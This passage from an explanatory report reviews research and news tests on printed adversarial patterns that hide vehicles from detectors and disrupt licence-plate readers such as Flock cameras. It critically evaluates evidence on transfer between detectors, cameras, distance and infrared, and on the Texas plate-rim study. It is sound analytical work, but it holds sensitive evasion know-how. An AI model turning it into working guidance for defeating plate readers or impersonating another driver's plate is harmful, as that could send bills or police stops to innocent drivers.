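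Swearingen told TechCrunch, "We proved it was effective," according to TechSpot. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was A Car* (2026) reported that the camera had recorded the Yaris but apparently had not classified it as a car. It cautioned that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video. Security blogger Graham Cluley's *An "invisible" car?* (2026) made the stronger claim that the detection software had "logged nothing".

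In September, after the video came out, Carscoops gave a less flattering account. The camera detected the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. It still detected the car with the body wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. When the testers also covered the windows, the camera failed to trigger.

The two accounts may be compatible. The August reports neither mention covered windows nor rule them out. If the windows were covered at Def Con, the early claim was true, but the driver could not have seen out properly. If they were bare, the camera missed the car on that occasion and detected it on others. Either way, the test does not show that wrapping the bodywork reliably hides a car from a Flock camera.

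The test also doesn't give a miss rate, because the reports don't say how many times the Yaris passed the camera. They also don't give the car's speed, the lighting or the camera's software version. After the car failed to evade the camera, the testers changed it and continued until the camera did not respond. A single success reached this way is weaker evidence than one from a set-up fixed in advance, and repeated passes would be needed to show that it wasn't a fluke. None of the reports quotes a reply from Flock.

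Swearingen also makes the broader claim that his project, noRecognition, has produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source algorithms he tried. Its software generates a pattern, checks whether a detection algorithm still finds the object, and adjusts the pattern if it does. He says this took about 31 million tests. According to TechSpot, the 11 algorithms include software used in systems associated with Flock's plate readers, Axon's body cameras and the face-recognition company Clearview AI. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* concluded that the patterns can therefore fool those companies' products.

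Success against an open-source detector may not carry over to a commercial one built on the same design. A company can train the design on its own pictures, choose its own threshold and add further checks, and the result may behave quite differently from the public version. The patterns were also developed against the same 11 algorithms they were tested on, so beating them shows only that the search succeeded. A fairer test uses a detector that had no part in the search. The camera at Def Con was probably the closest to this, and according to the September account, the wrapped bodywork did not evade it.

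Independent researchers cannot easily check the claim about the 11 algorithms, because Swearingen is keeping his strongest patterns private and Jalopnik found his material light on technical detail. He also has a financial interest in the claim. TechSpot reports a crowdfunding campaign for T-shirts and hoodies, with vehicle skins as a possible later product. Still, public detectors without defences have repeatedly failed in published tests, so a long search against 11 of them could well have succeeded. But fooling public detectors is a much smaller achievement than fooling the cameras on the street.

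### One score, two thresholds

According to Swearingen, a Flock camera saves a photograph only if it detects a car with at least 75% confidence. Di and colleagues used a threshold of 25%. A wrap that lowers confidence to 50% could therefore stop a Flock camera from saving a photograph but still fail by Di and colleagues' standard.

In the Peugeot picture that Di and colleagues present as a failed attack, the wrap lowered the detection score from 0.90 to 0.74. With the threshold at 0.75, the car would be a miss. To hide a car that scores 0.90, a pattern has to lower the score by more than 0.65 at a threshold of 0.25, but by only a little over 0.15 at a threshold of 0.75.

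So the Peugeot miss rates might have been much higher under a stricter threshold. The plain car's miss rates would also have risen, because an ordinary car that is far away or partly hidden may score 0.70 with no pattern on it. Only the difference between the two would be due to the wrap. Di and colleagues do not report results at other thresholds.

Scores from different detectors are not on a common scale either. In many pictures, SSD drew a correct box around the plain Peugeot but scored it below 0.25, while RT-DETR never missed the plain car at that threshold. So a score of 0.74 from one of Di and colleagues' detectors does not correspond to 74% on a Flock camera.

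The 75% figure is Swearingen's. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, would not give even the threshold for reading plates when the motoring journalist Joel Feder asked him shortly before Def Con (*Flock's CEO Faced Me After Its Cameras Led to My Wrongful Stop*, 2026). Langley did say that if the system reads every character but one with 99% confidence, and that one with only 80%, it sends the police no alert but still saves the image. The software reads characters at a later stage than the one Swearingen was attacking, but Langley's example shows that the system can keep a record despite a low score at one stage.

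The plain Yaris scored between 90% and 100%. If the 75% detection threshold is right, wrapping the bodywork lowered that score by no more than 25 points whenever the camera still detected the car.

### Windows, wheels and outline

Both tests suggest that a detector can recognise a car by the parts that a wrap leaves unchanged. Di and colleagues point to the windows, wheels, headlights and bumpers, and to the car's outline, which a thin film cannot change. The detectors' wrong labels support this explanation. At ground level, where these parts were in view, some of the wrong labels were close, such as "truck" or "bus". From the drone, where few of these parts were visible, the wrong labels included "snowboard" and "bottle".

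Swearingen had the same difficulty with the wheels of the Yaris, according to Cluley. Carscoops adds, without giving a source, that Flock's cameras detect a vehicle's heat signature. If so, a pattern designed for ordinary pictures would have no obvious way to counter this.

The windows appear to have mattered most on the Yaris, since the camera kept detecting the car until they were covered. But covering them both hid a familiar feature of cars and enlarged the patterned area. The reports mention no test with the windows covered in plain material, which would have helped separate the two effects. Bare windows also weakened the attack in the overhead study by Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, but that study did not separate the effects either.

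A driver must be able to see through the windows and the wheels must turn, so a usable wrap has to leave at least some of these features in view. The version of the Yaris that escaped the camera did not meet that condition.

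## When does a pattern work on a different detector or a different camera?

Someone who buys a wrap can't know which camera will photograph the car or which detector will process the picture. In published tests, patterns usually keep some of their effect on detectors they were not made for, but the share they keep ranges from most to almost none. Fewer studies have tested a different camera, and most of those used people carrying printed patches rather than cars.

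A pattern can fail because the camera blurs away a pattern that would have fooled the detector, or because the detector finds the car even when the camera records every detail of the pattern.

### Why detectors share weaknesses

Most public detectors learn from the same photographs, usually the COCO dataset, and many start from a network already trained to classify images from ImageNet, a larger collection. If a local shape, such as a wheel arch over a dark tyre, helps predict "car" in those photographs, networks of different designs will tend to learn it. A pattern that disturbs that shape can then lower the "car" score in all of them.

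*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) tested whether patches work on different detectors, using people rather than vehicles. The team pasted computed patches over people's bodies in photographs and measured how well eight detectors still found them. Four were public models. The other four were copies with the same designs but different internal values, because the team had trained them from scratch, without any attack images. The patch for YOLOv2 lowered average precision from 63.6% to 10.7% on the original and from 62.7% to 7.5% on the copy, so it did not depend on one particular set of values.

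Wu and colleagues conclude that all the patches transferred well to the copies, but the YOLOv3 patch is a partial exception. It lowered the original detector's AP by 64 points and the copy's by only 38.

The next table gives AP for three of the public detectors, with patches made for each of them and a plain grey patch for comparison.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2% | 63.6% | 81.6% |
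| Plain grey | 50.0% | 48.0% | 65.6% |
| Made for Faster R-CNN | 23.5% | 22.6% | 40.2% |
| Made for YOLOv2 | 21.5% | 10.7% | 18.1% |
| Made for YOLOv3 | 31.5% | 20.0% | 17.8% |

Transfer between detectors was uneven. The YOLOv2 patch worked slightly better on Faster R-CNN than the patch made for Faster R-CNN did, while the Faster R-CNN patch lost much of its effect on YOLOv3. The grey patch also reduced detection considerably just by covering part of the body, which accounts for more than half of the YOLOv2 patch's effect on Faster R-CNN.

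How well the patches worked also depended on the detector's training data. They still worked on detectors trained on another collection of photographs, but less well on detectors trained on COCO. This fits Di and colleagues' suggestion that a large, varied training set helps protect a detector.

Patterns transferred less well between detectors when they were printed than when they were tested digitally. Sweatshirts printed with YOLOv2 patterns hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but did not work well against other detectors. The team also printed the YOLOv2 patch as a poster and photographed it upside down. It performed poorly despite having the same colours and shapes, so the detector was responding to something more specific than a busy print.

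### ACTIVE on 15 models

The best-known early transfer test for vehicles used ACTIVE, the 2023 pattern that Suryanto compared with graffiti. The study's 15 models were 12 detectors and three segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The team computed the pattern against YOLOv3 only. In one simulated test, they put it on five cars not used in computing it and ran six detectors on the images. The table gives AP50.

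| Detector | Plain car | Random pattern | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (white-box) | 85.98% | 66.93% | 22.55% |
| YOLOv7 | 92.54% | 85.65% | 41.55% |
| Dynamic R-CNN | 83.20% | 69.59% | 30.38% |
| Sparse R-CNN | 82.55% | 70.43% | 42.00% |
| Deformable DETR | 83.83% | 47.77% | 14.69% |
| PVT | 88.59% | 78.42% | 51.54% |

The score fell most on Deformable DETR, even though the pattern was made for a different detector. But Deformable DETR did badly with any unusual paint, and the random pattern alone lowered its score by 36 points. A better measure of transfer is how much further ACTIVE lowered the score than the random pattern did. That difference was 44 points on both YOLOv3 and YOLOv7, 39 on Dynamic R-CNN, 33 on Deformable DETR, and 27 to 28 on PVT and Sparse R-CNN. So the added effect of the computed pattern carried over almost fully to a later YOLO model and lost up to two-fifths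 of its strength on the other detectors.

The segmentation models were no safer. They labelled about 90% of the plain car's pixels correctly, but only 17% to 32% with ACTIVE.

The team then printed the pattern for a 1:10 model of a Tesla. AP50 fell from 90.83% to 8.75% on YOLOv3. On four other detectors, it fell from 81–96% on the plain model to 26–49%. This test had no random pattern for comparison.

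### Newer detectors

Separate studies tested ACTIVE and its rivals on different images. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) removed that problem by testing published patterns in the CARLA simulator with the same locations, weather and camera positions. Each pattern appeared in 7,200 images. The benchmark has 48 detectors and includes plain and random-noise versions for comparison.

On vehicles, ACTIVE cut recall by more than 70% in some cases, while other patterns never cut it by as much as 20%. The weak results are less informative than they look, because some of the patterns were designed to attack aerial detectors or software that estimates distance, not to hide a car from an ordinary detector.

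Most patterns worked poorly against RTMDet, EfficientNet and the YOLO models in the benchmark, the latest of which is YOLOv8, from 2023. Lian and colleagues think attack methods have lagged behind the development of detectors. But some of the most accurate detectors were easier to fool than less accurate ones, so an operator can't assume that an upgrade chosen for accuracy will also help against patterns.

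Lian and colleagues describe the 0.5 in their recall measure as a confidence threshold, but in standard usage it is the required overlap between boxes. If it is the overlap, their recall figures may include boxes with very low confidence scores, and a system with a fixed confidence threshold would miss more cars than the benchmark suggests.

A printed test on people also gave mixed results. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, computed a patch against YOLOv5 and photographed people holding it at seven distances. YOLOv5 missed 74% of them, and YOLOv8, a later relative, missed 49%. Deformable DETR missed 63% despite its very different design, and four other detectors missed between 26% and 34%. How closely a detector is related to the one attacked is therefore only a rough guide to whether a patch will transfer.

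The same team computed a second patch against two detectors together, and it made five other detectors miss at least 75% of the people. Wu and colleagues had found a less consistent benefit. In their main digital tests, patches made for several detectors did better than those made for Faster R-CNN alone, but usually worse than the patch made for YOLOv2 alone. On other photo collections, the patches made for several detectors worked best. Computing a pattern against more than one model can evidently improve transfer greatly, but the result depends on the models and the method.

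Di and colleagues' Peugeot test is the most relevant vehicle evidence for detectors released since 2023. YOLO11 and RT-DETR rarely missed the wrapped car, although its pattern had been made for the older YOLOv3.

### What breaks the transfer

Architecture matters because detectors use the same features in different ways. With a two-stage detector, a pattern may have to mislead both stages. A transformer-based detector can relate distant parts of the picture to each other, so it may use the road or a visible wheel to recognize a car whose door is confusing. But ACTIVE affected PVT and Deformable DETR very differently, although both use transformers, so knowing only that a detector uses a transformer is little help in predicting whether a pattern will work on it.

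A new version of a detector often changes the training recipe as well as the design. Modern recipes crop, recolour and combine the training pictures, so the network has to cope with missing or misleading cues. In Burgert and colleagues' tests on classifiers, a modern recipe made a network much less dependent on local shape. Such a change could weaken an old pattern even if the developers weren't trying to defend against it. This may partly explain why older patterns performed poorly in PADetBench, but the benchmark did not test recipes separately.

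Training data is probably the largest unknown for plate readers. A detector trained on a company's own roadside pictures, taken from its cameras' usual height and angle and including rain, glare and darkness, may share fewer weaknesses with public models trained on COCO. The studies above tested only public detectors or copies of them.

### From ink to pixels

Different cameras can give the same detector different pictures of the same wrap. A pattern first loses effectiveness at the printer, which cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. To test how much such steps matter, Wu and colleagues made "paper dolls" by laying printed patches on printed photographs of people, then photographed them. The patches worked only slightly better on the dolls than on life-size posters, and worse than in the purely digital test. The team concluded that most of the loss comes from the camera's processing,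 the limited number of pixels and file compression. That is plausible, but the experiment used only 20 source pictures, and it can't cleanly separate the camera's effects from the printer's because each doll had passed through both.

Gloss adds reflections of the sky and surroundings on top of the printed colours. Suryanto's team tested the older FCA pattern first in the simple renderer used to compute it and then in a simulator with realistic reflections. The pattern lowered YOLOv3's AP50 from 99.57% on the plain car to 52.05% in the simple renderer, but only to 92.28% in the simulator. The team found that reflections from the car's metallic surface mostly covered the pattern. Di and colleagues used matte film on the Peugeot, so reflections probably had little effect on their result.

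Light also changes the colours, and dim light adds noise to the picture, which may help explain some of the weaker low-light results on the toy car and the Peugeot. Lian and colleagues also found that weather, distance and viewing angle could easily change a pattern's results.

Air has a further effect over distance. It scatters some of the light from the car away from the camera and scatters skylight into the view. Cheng and colleagues use a standard formula for this:

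recorded colour = object colour × e^(−βd) + sky colour × (1 − e^(−βd))

Here d is the distance and β measures how strongly the air scatters light. By the usual definition of visibility, β is about 3.9 divided by the visibility. On a clear day with 20 km visibility, skylight makes up less than 1% of the recorded colour at 40 metres. In fog with 200 metres visibility, skylight's share rises to about 54%, so the pattern loses more than half its contrast. The car's own features lose contrast too, so fog does not necessarily help the detector.

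The lens blurs the picture slightly, and many cameras have a filter that blurs it a little more to prevent false stripes. Each sensor cell then averages the light that falls on it, so a cell that covers both a black patch and a white one records grey.

These steps can remove most of a pattern's effect. Cheng and colleagues printed two patches and photographed people with them at 3.5 to 41 metres. YOLOv5 missed an average of 22% of the people with a patch computed using the method of earlier studies, which only shrinks the picture to imitate distance. It missed 65% with a patch computed using a model of haze, blur and camera filters. The team also found that the best coarse design at close range differs from the best one far away, so a pattern can work in one part of a camera's view and fail in another.

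### How many pixels a 10 cm element covers

The size of a pattern element on the sensor follows from simple geometry. For a surface facing the camera:

pixels = (focal length × element width) / (distance × pixel width)

*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (Phan, Mannan and Heide, 2021) used a 12.5 mm Fujinon lens and a Sony IMX249 sensor in its experiments. The sensor is 1,920 pixels wide, with pixels 5.86 micrometres across. With this camera, for example, a patch of the pattern 10 cm wide forms an image 0.125 mm wide at 10 metres, or about 21 pixels. At 40 metres, it covers about five pixels.

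Many detectors shrink the picture before processing it. Reducing the width from 1,920 pixels to 640 makes every object a third as wide.

| Width in pixels | At 10 metres | At 40 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm element on the sensor | 21.3 | 5.3 |
| 10 cm element after shrinking | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| 4.5-metre car, side-on, after shrinking | 320 | 80 |

At 40 metres, the car is still 80 pixels wide in the detector's input image, which is often enough for the detector to recognise it. But each 10 cm element of the wrap covers less than two pixels and blends with its neighbours. Larger areas of colour remain visible, so the detector receives a blurred version of the pattern, which may or may not still affect detection.

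Real viewing conditions are usually worse for the pattern than this calculation assumes. If a door is turned 60 degrees away from the camera, the pattern elements on it appear half as wide. Blur also spreads each element over more pixels without adding detail.

A longer 50 mm lens on the same sensor would give four times as many pixels at each distance, but it would cover a much narrower stretch of road. A camera that can read a plate has to record characters only a few centimetres wide, so it should also record a 10 cm element on the bodywork nearby. Low resolution in the captured image is therefore unlikely to stop a wrap from working. The software may still shrink the image before it looks for vehicles, and different systems may shrink it by different amounts.

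### Camera processing and compression

A processor in the camera turns the sensor's raw output into a photograph by filling in missing colours, correcting the white balance, removing noise and often sharpening the result. Manufacturers do this differently, so two cameras can produce slightly different pixels from the same scene.

Phan and colleagues measured how much those differences can matter. They displayed pictures on a monitor, photographed them, and made faint changes to the raw data to fool an image classifier. They then passed the same altered data through four image processors, two hardware and two simulated in software. An attack made for one processor succeeded 93% to 98% of the time on that processor, but mostly caused errors 15% to 40% of the time on the others. The exception was an attack made for one software processor, which caused errors 94% of the time on the other software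 processor, possibly because the two shared their main colour-reconstruction step.

The team also designed attacks to work on only one processor. Those aimed at the hardware processors succeeded more than 92% of the time on their target and affected each of the other processors less than 5% of the time. Cameras that run the same classifier can thus respond to the same scene in opposite ways. These figures are only suggestive for a wrap, because the team used changes too faint for people to notice and added them after the sensor had captured the picture. A wrap has bold colours, which noise removal is much less likely to erase.

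In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) photographed a person with each printed patch 20 times using each of six cameras. The detector reliably found people without patches on all six cameras. With a patch design from 2019, it missed the person in seven of the Canon photographs, four each from the Sony, Huawei and Samsung, two from the Redmi and none from the iPhone. With so few photographs, the difference between four and seven could easily be chance, but the difference between seven and none is harder to dismiss.

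Wei and colleagues designed their own patch to account for differences in camera processing, and it succeeded in 90% to 100% of the photographs from each camera. Without that part of the method, the success rate was between 55% and 85%. Modelling the camera explains only about a third of the improvement over the 2019 patch. All these tests used the detector that the new patch was designed to fool, so they show that a pattern can transfer between cameras when the detector is known, but not what happens when both are unknown.

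In Wei and colleagues' digital tests, simulated camera processing raised the 2019 patch's success rate from 19.7% to between 22.9% and 38.3%, depending on the settings. A patch of random noise also became more successful, so the processing probably made people slightly harder to detect in general. The results for the 2019 patch therefore don't support Wei and colleagues' description of camera processing as a natural defence that weakens attacks.

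Cheng and colleagues found smaller differences between cameras. Their main patch succeeded 74% of the time with the phone used for most of the study, and 68% and 72% of the time with two other phones. Modern phones may be more like each other than like a roadside camera, which often has an infrared lamp and a fixed exposure.

JPEG compression barely weakened the main patch tested by Wei and colleagues, even though it discards some fine detail. When they compressed their photographs, the patch's success rate fell only from 95.8% to 93.3%. The success rates of two simpler versions rose from about 70% to about 90%, and the team does not explain why. These results suggest that compression is not a reliable defence, though heavily compressed video from a roadside camera might behave differently.

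### The TNO range study

In a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) attacked a detector on infrared video of military and civilian vehicles. They computed a noise pattern from vehicles at 1,500 metres and tested it on vehicles at seven other distances between 1,000 and 4,500 metres. It lowered the detector's mean AP by an average of 89%, while random noise lowered it by about 1%. This may suggest that distance has little effect on the attack.

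The team laid this noise over the whole video frame after the camera had recorded it, so the noise stayed equally large and sharp at every distance. A pattern printed on a car would have appeared smaller as the car got farther away, and its image would have passed through the air, lens and sensor. The study therefore measures what an intruder with access to the video could do, which is a different threat from a wrap.

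Even for that threat, the abstract slightly overstates the results. It gives a median reduction of more than 95% across distances, but the median of the seven published figures is about 90%. The 100% reduction at 4,500 metres also means little, because the detector's mean AP at that distance was only 0.10 before the attack.

### Infrared cameras

A printed pattern works by changing how much of each colour a surface reflects, which is what an ordinary camera records. A thermal camera instead records the heat the surface radiates. Red and blue panels at the same temperature can look almost identical in a thermal image, so a printed pattern may largely disappear.

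TNO's results suggest a second obstacle, which is that noise computed for one kind of image may not work well on another. When van Lier and colleagues added noise computed for visible-light video to infrared video, detection fell by only 7% in daytime scenes and 2% at night. They added the noise digitally, so the camera could not have erased it. It failed because infrared images look different and the team had trained a separate detector for each kind. Even noise computed for daytime infrared lost much of its effect on night-time infrared, where it reduced detection by 39%.

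Thermal detectors can be attacked too, but this requires a different kind of design. For *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) made stickers that change how much heat a car's surface radiates. They tested them on two full-size Mercedes cars, taking 3,688 images with a thermal camera from many angles and distances. Faster R-CNN missed the cars 91.49% of the time with the computed stickers, 6.21% with randomly shaped stickers, and 0.66% with no stickers. After the engine had been off for an hour, the attack's success rate was still 88.42%.

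The comparison with random stickers makes this one of the better-controlled tests on full-size cars, but it used the detector that the adversarial stickers were designed to fool. Zhu and colleagues tested transfer to six other detectors only in simulation, with miss rates of 73% to 96%. Random shapes produced miss rates of 17% to 50% in the same simulation, so some of these detectors were not very reliable on altered cars even without an adversarial pattern.

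Most infrared plate readers light the plate with near-infrared, which is just beyond the red that people can see, and record the reflection rather than heat. Inks that look different to people may reflect near-infrared about equally, so a colourful pattern could lose contrast or vanish. Other inks may keep their contrast. TNO's infrared video and Zhu's camera both recorded heat, so neither study can show whether a pattern would stay visible to a plate reader.

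### Conditions, evidence and confidence

The confidence ratings in the table apply to wrapped vehicles, so good evidence about people counts for less.

| What changes | Evidence | Likely effect on the pattern | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same detector design, trained again without attack images | Wu and colleagues, digital patches on people | Keeps much of its effect, with some large losses | Moderate |
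| Another public detector | Suryanto and Lian and colleagues in simulation; Di and colleagues on a full-size car | Usually weaker, by very different amounts | High that it varies; low for any particular detector |
| A commercial detector | The Toyota test | Unknown | Low |
| Glossy instead of matte surface | Suryanto, one pattern in simulation | Reflections can hide most of it | Moderate |
| Greater distance | Cheng and colleagues, people at up to 41 metres; the pixel calculation | Loses fine detail first; coarse areas may still work | High for the loss of detail; moderate for the effect on detection |
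| Another visible-light camera | Wei and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, printed patches on people | From little change to complete failure | Moderate |
| Another image processor | Phan and colleagues, faint digital changes and a classifier | Can weaken faint patterns greatly; bold prints probably less | Low |
| JPEG compression | Wei and colleagues, printed patches on people | Little loss, and sometimes a gain | Low to moderate |
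| Visible light to thermal infrared | Van Lier and colleagues, digital noise; the physics of heat radiation | Loses most or all of its effect | High |
| Visible light to near-infrared | No direct test in these studies | Depends on the inks | Low |

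## What is known about printed patterns that disrupt plate reading?

Wrapping the bodywork does not stop a camera from reading the plate if the software searches for plates directly. Some researchers have therefore attacked plate reading with printed borders, altered plates and light. They have made several readers fail at distances of up to about 15 metres, usually with full knowledge of the software. In the most thorough outdoor test, a printed border cut correct readings by about half. But it backfired when a flash lit the plate, and roadside plate readers usually have their own light source.

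### A small, bright target

A standard American plate is about 30 cm wide and 15 cm high. With the camera from the earlier pixel calculation, it would be 64 pixels wide at 10 metres and 16 at 40 metres, which is too few to make six or seven characters legible. With so few pixels per character, a small disturbance can turn one letter into another.

Plates, however, are designed to be read. Their characters, colours and layout follow a standard, so developers can train a reader for that narrow task and have it reject numbers that don't fit a valid format. The surface is also retroreflective, meaning it sends light back towards the source, so the plate looks bright under a camera's lamp while ordinary print beside it stays fairly dark.

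A pattern can disrupt either the plate detector or the character reader. A pattern printed around the plate is less able to disrupt the character reader if the detector draws a tight box, because most of the plate's surroundings are then cropped out before the image reaches the character reader.

### Missed, misread or mistaken for another car

A pattern can make the system miss the plate and store no number, or misread the plate and file the car under a wrong number. An attacker may also try to make the reader return a specific wrong number, which researchers call impersonation.

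Impersonation can harm a driver who was nowhere near the camera. That driver may receive another driver's toll or parking bill, or appear in a police search as having passed the scene of a crime. If police then add the plate number to a wanted list, they may stop the driver weeks later.

Even an ordinary misread can lead to a dangerous stop. According to da Costa's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap*, a Flock camera in Toledo read a 7 as a 2 and flagged a driver's pickup as stolen. The stop, in April 2024, ended with a police dog attack and a wrongful arrest, and the driver later received a $35,000 settlement.

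A person who looks at the picture can catch this kind of mistake. Before any stop, the Roseville Police Department in California requires a dispatcher to compare the picture with the listed plate and an officer to check the plate on the car. These checks should also expose an impersonated plate, because people can still read the real number. But an automatic toll bill may go out before anyone looks at the picture.

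### The Texas rim study

The April 2026 University of Texas study by Kalidasu and Ganapathy covers one car, one plate and one open-source reader, fast-alpr, whose internals they could inspect. They made two printed rims, one meant to disrupt reading in any way and the other to make the reader return a chosen number that differed from the real one in only two characters. Commercial AI assistants wrote all the code, and the attack cost less than $100.

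They photographed the car from a grid of 90 positions, between 1.5 and 15 metres from the plate and up to 6 metres to either side. They did this in full sun, at dusk, at night under dim street lights, and at night with a camera flash. They also took pictures from a drone in full sun, at heights of 0.5 to 3.5 metres. For comparison, they took the same pictures with no rim. They also pasted the rims digitally into the grid pictures that showed the plain plate.

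| | Disruption rim | Impersonation rim |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in correct readings, printed | 49.2% | 39.8% |
| Fall in correct readings, digital | 72.5% | 56.7% |
| Chosen number returned, printed | Not applicable | 13.8% |
| Chosen number returned, digital | Not applicable | 15.9% |
| Fall in the plate detector's confidence, printed | 17.8% | 3.2% |

The falls are relative. If the reader had read 80 of 100 plain plates correctly, a fall of 49.2% would leave about 41.

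The disruption rim worked best in full sun, where correct readings fell by 60.0%. The impersonation rim worked best at dusk, when the plate reader returned the chosen number in 17.8% of the pictures (about 16 of 90). The paper's abstract gives the two figures together, but they come from different rims and lighting, and each is the best of four results.

With the flash, the disruption rim helped the plate reader. Correct readings rose by 35%, and the number of plates the detector missed fell by 44.3%. Kalidasu and Ganapathy had expected the rims to fail in this light, but not to improve the reading. They think the main difficulty in the flash pictures was locating the plain plate, and that the rim made this easier. Once the detector had found the plate, its brightly lit characters were easy to read.

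Distance mattered much more than angle to the detector's confidence, with or without a rim. The pair measured each relationship with a statistic that runs from 0, for no relationship, to 1. For the plain plate, it was 0.53 for distance and 0.14 for angle, the latter barely more than chance would produce. With the disruption rim, the figures were 0.52 and 0.12. (The paper reports that the distance figure fell by 0.11, which doesn't match its own two values.) The rim therefore didn't make the reader noticeably more sensitive to the camera's position. However, the statistic doesn't show how many correct readings the rim prevented at each distance, so we can't tell from it whether the rim worked as well at 15 metres as at 3.

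The two researchers computed the rims against a small plate detector. It often missed even the plain plate at long range, so they used a larger version for the grid pictures. The disruption rim lowered the small detector's confidence by 20.5% on average and the larger one's by 14.2%, so the effect carried over to the larger version at about two-thirds strength. They didn't test a detector of a different design.

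They also did not test an ordinary patterned border of the same size, so some of the effect may come from having any busy print next to the plate. In a digital test, the full version removed 72.5% of the correct readings, while two of the simplified rims, made without parts of the method, still removed 43% to 45%. This is only indirect evidence because the simplified rims were also computed patterns, so the share of the effect due to busy print alone remains unknown.

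These results don't show how the rims would affect a commercial reader. Kalidasu and Ganapathy don't claim that their rims would work on another plate, vehicle or system, and they chose not to test commercial systems, to avoid enabling real harm. They list infrared cameras as a subject for future work. The disruption rim failed completely in the pictures taken with a phone's flash, which are probably the closest of the four sets to what a roadside infrared reader records at night, although the reader's infrared lamp and filter would produce a different image.

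### Is the rim legal in Texas?

The term "street-legal" in the study's title rests on Kalidasu and Ganapathy's own reading of Texas law. The state's plate statute covers coatings and coverings on a plate, and attached stickers, decals and other insignia. The pair argue that a border entirely outside the plate is none of these, and cite a 2002 federal appeals court ruling that a plate frame is not an "insignia". Courts also held in 2006 and 2007 that a frame can be illegal if it covers part of the plate's text, but the study's border covers none of it.

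The argument is reasonable, but no ruling the pair cite concerns a border designed to defeat plate readers, which a judge might treat differently from a dealer's frame. It also applies only to Texas, and they note that the rules vary widely from place to place. They required the design to be legal because police could do little to stop an attack that breaks no law.

### Earlier attacks on plate readers

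For *RoLMA* (2019), Zha, Meng and colleagues projected small bright spots of light onto a plate instead of printing a pattern, and filmed it from 2 to 3 metres behind the stationary car. HyperLPR, an open-source reader whose design they knew, misread 843 of the 922 usable video frames, or 91%. That rate excludes almost 700 other frames that the team discarded as too blurred.

Their digital test had a better control than most of the vehicle studies. On 2,000 pictures of plates, the computed spots caused a misreading 97.3% of the time and random spots only 1.9% of the time, so the computation clearly mattered. The method would probably be illegal in Texas, where, according to Kalidasu and Ganapathy, the law explicitly forbids illuminated devices that interfere with reading a plate.

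Spot Evasion, a 2020 method, imitated splashes of mud. Kalidasu and Ganapathy's review lists it as a black-box attack tested only on digital images. They consider dirt-like spots perhaps the hardest attack to deal with, because computed spots are hard to tell from real dirt. Their review also covers a 2024 attack that, like their own attack, used a rim. It succeeded in 95.6% of digital tests, but its only physical test used one picture, taken in ideal conditions.

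Yang, Tsai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Digital Domain*, had patterned aluminium plates made to evade detection by SSD, the older detector also used in the Peugeot test. They filmed the plates outdoors on a parked car from 1 to 5 metres away. SSD detected the plain plate in 97.0% of the video frames and the most effective patterned plate in 26.8%.

The team then ran the videos through a commercial plate-reading service and through OpenALPR, which at the time relied mainly on traditional image processing rather than a neural network. Outdoors, the commercial service never found the most effective plate, and OpenALPR found it in 0.3% of frames. The pattern on that plate also disturbed the characters, so these failures may be due as much to defacement as to an adversarial pattern that transfers between very different programs. When the team kept the pattern off the characters, the two readers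 found the plates in 50% to 89% of the outdoor frames.

These results are at least six years old, and both products have probably changed since. Even then, retraining SSD with only 20 adversarial pictures raised its detection rate for every patterned plate, indoors and outdoors.

### What survives printing

A pattern that works on screen may stop working once it is printed and photographed. Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images* by making faint changes to the plate itself. They knew the internals of the plate detector, a version of SSD that had found every plate in its ordinary test.

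A basic digital attack hid the plate in all 20 test pictures, but the team says it stopped working on paper. Two sturdier attacks each hid the plate in 19 pictures on screen. When the team printed those 19 pictures and photographed them with a phone, the first attack still worked on 11 and the second, which had included a simulation of printing and recapture, worked on 14.

The paper reports these results as 58% and 74% because it leaves out the picture on which each attack had already failed. Out of all 20 pictures, they are 55% and 70%. The attacks differ by only three pictures, and the simulation may not explain the whole difference, because the team also allowed the second attack to make stronger changes.

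The conditions were also easy. The prints lay flat on a table under indoor lighting and were photographed from straight above with the phone. None of the plates was mounted on a car, and ordinary paper doesn't reflect light back as a real plate does. The results include no figure for unaltered plates printed and photographed in the same way, so the detector might have missed a few of those as well.

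Both kinds of attack therefore work less well in print than on screen. In the Texas study too, the disruption rim cut correct readings by 72.5% when pasted in digitally and by 49.2% when printed, although only the printed figure includes the drone pictures.

### How often plate readers fail without any pattern

The Roseville Police Department checked 1,427 alerts from Flock cameras in 2023 and 2024 about stolen cars and cars linked to felonies. It reported that 1,011 of them, or 71%, were misreads, and that none of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest. Jalopnik covered the result in *Flock Cameras In This California Town*, under a headline stating that the cameras get plates right only 29% of the time.

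That headline is wrong because the 29% is a share of alerts, and the system sends an alert only when a reading matches a list of wanted plates. Very few passing cars are wanted, so even a low rate of misreadings can set off more alerts than the wanted cars do.

Suppose cameras read a million plates and get 99% of them right. If one in 200 of the 10,000 misreadings happens to match a wanted plate, there are 50 false alerts. If 20 wanted cars also pass and the cameras read all their plates correctly, there are 70 alerts, and 71% of them are false.

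The Roseville figure is thus compatible with the 93% to 99% accuracy that Flock has claimed at various times, according to Jalopnik, but it doesn't confirm that claim. A wanted car whose plate the camera misreads usually sets off no alert, so the police count leaves it out, and Jalopnik reports that the system did miss wanted vehicles. To find the true error rate, people would have to check a random sample of all readings. Carscoops (2026) reports internal emails showing that Flock's engineers worked on recurring accuracy problems in the city.

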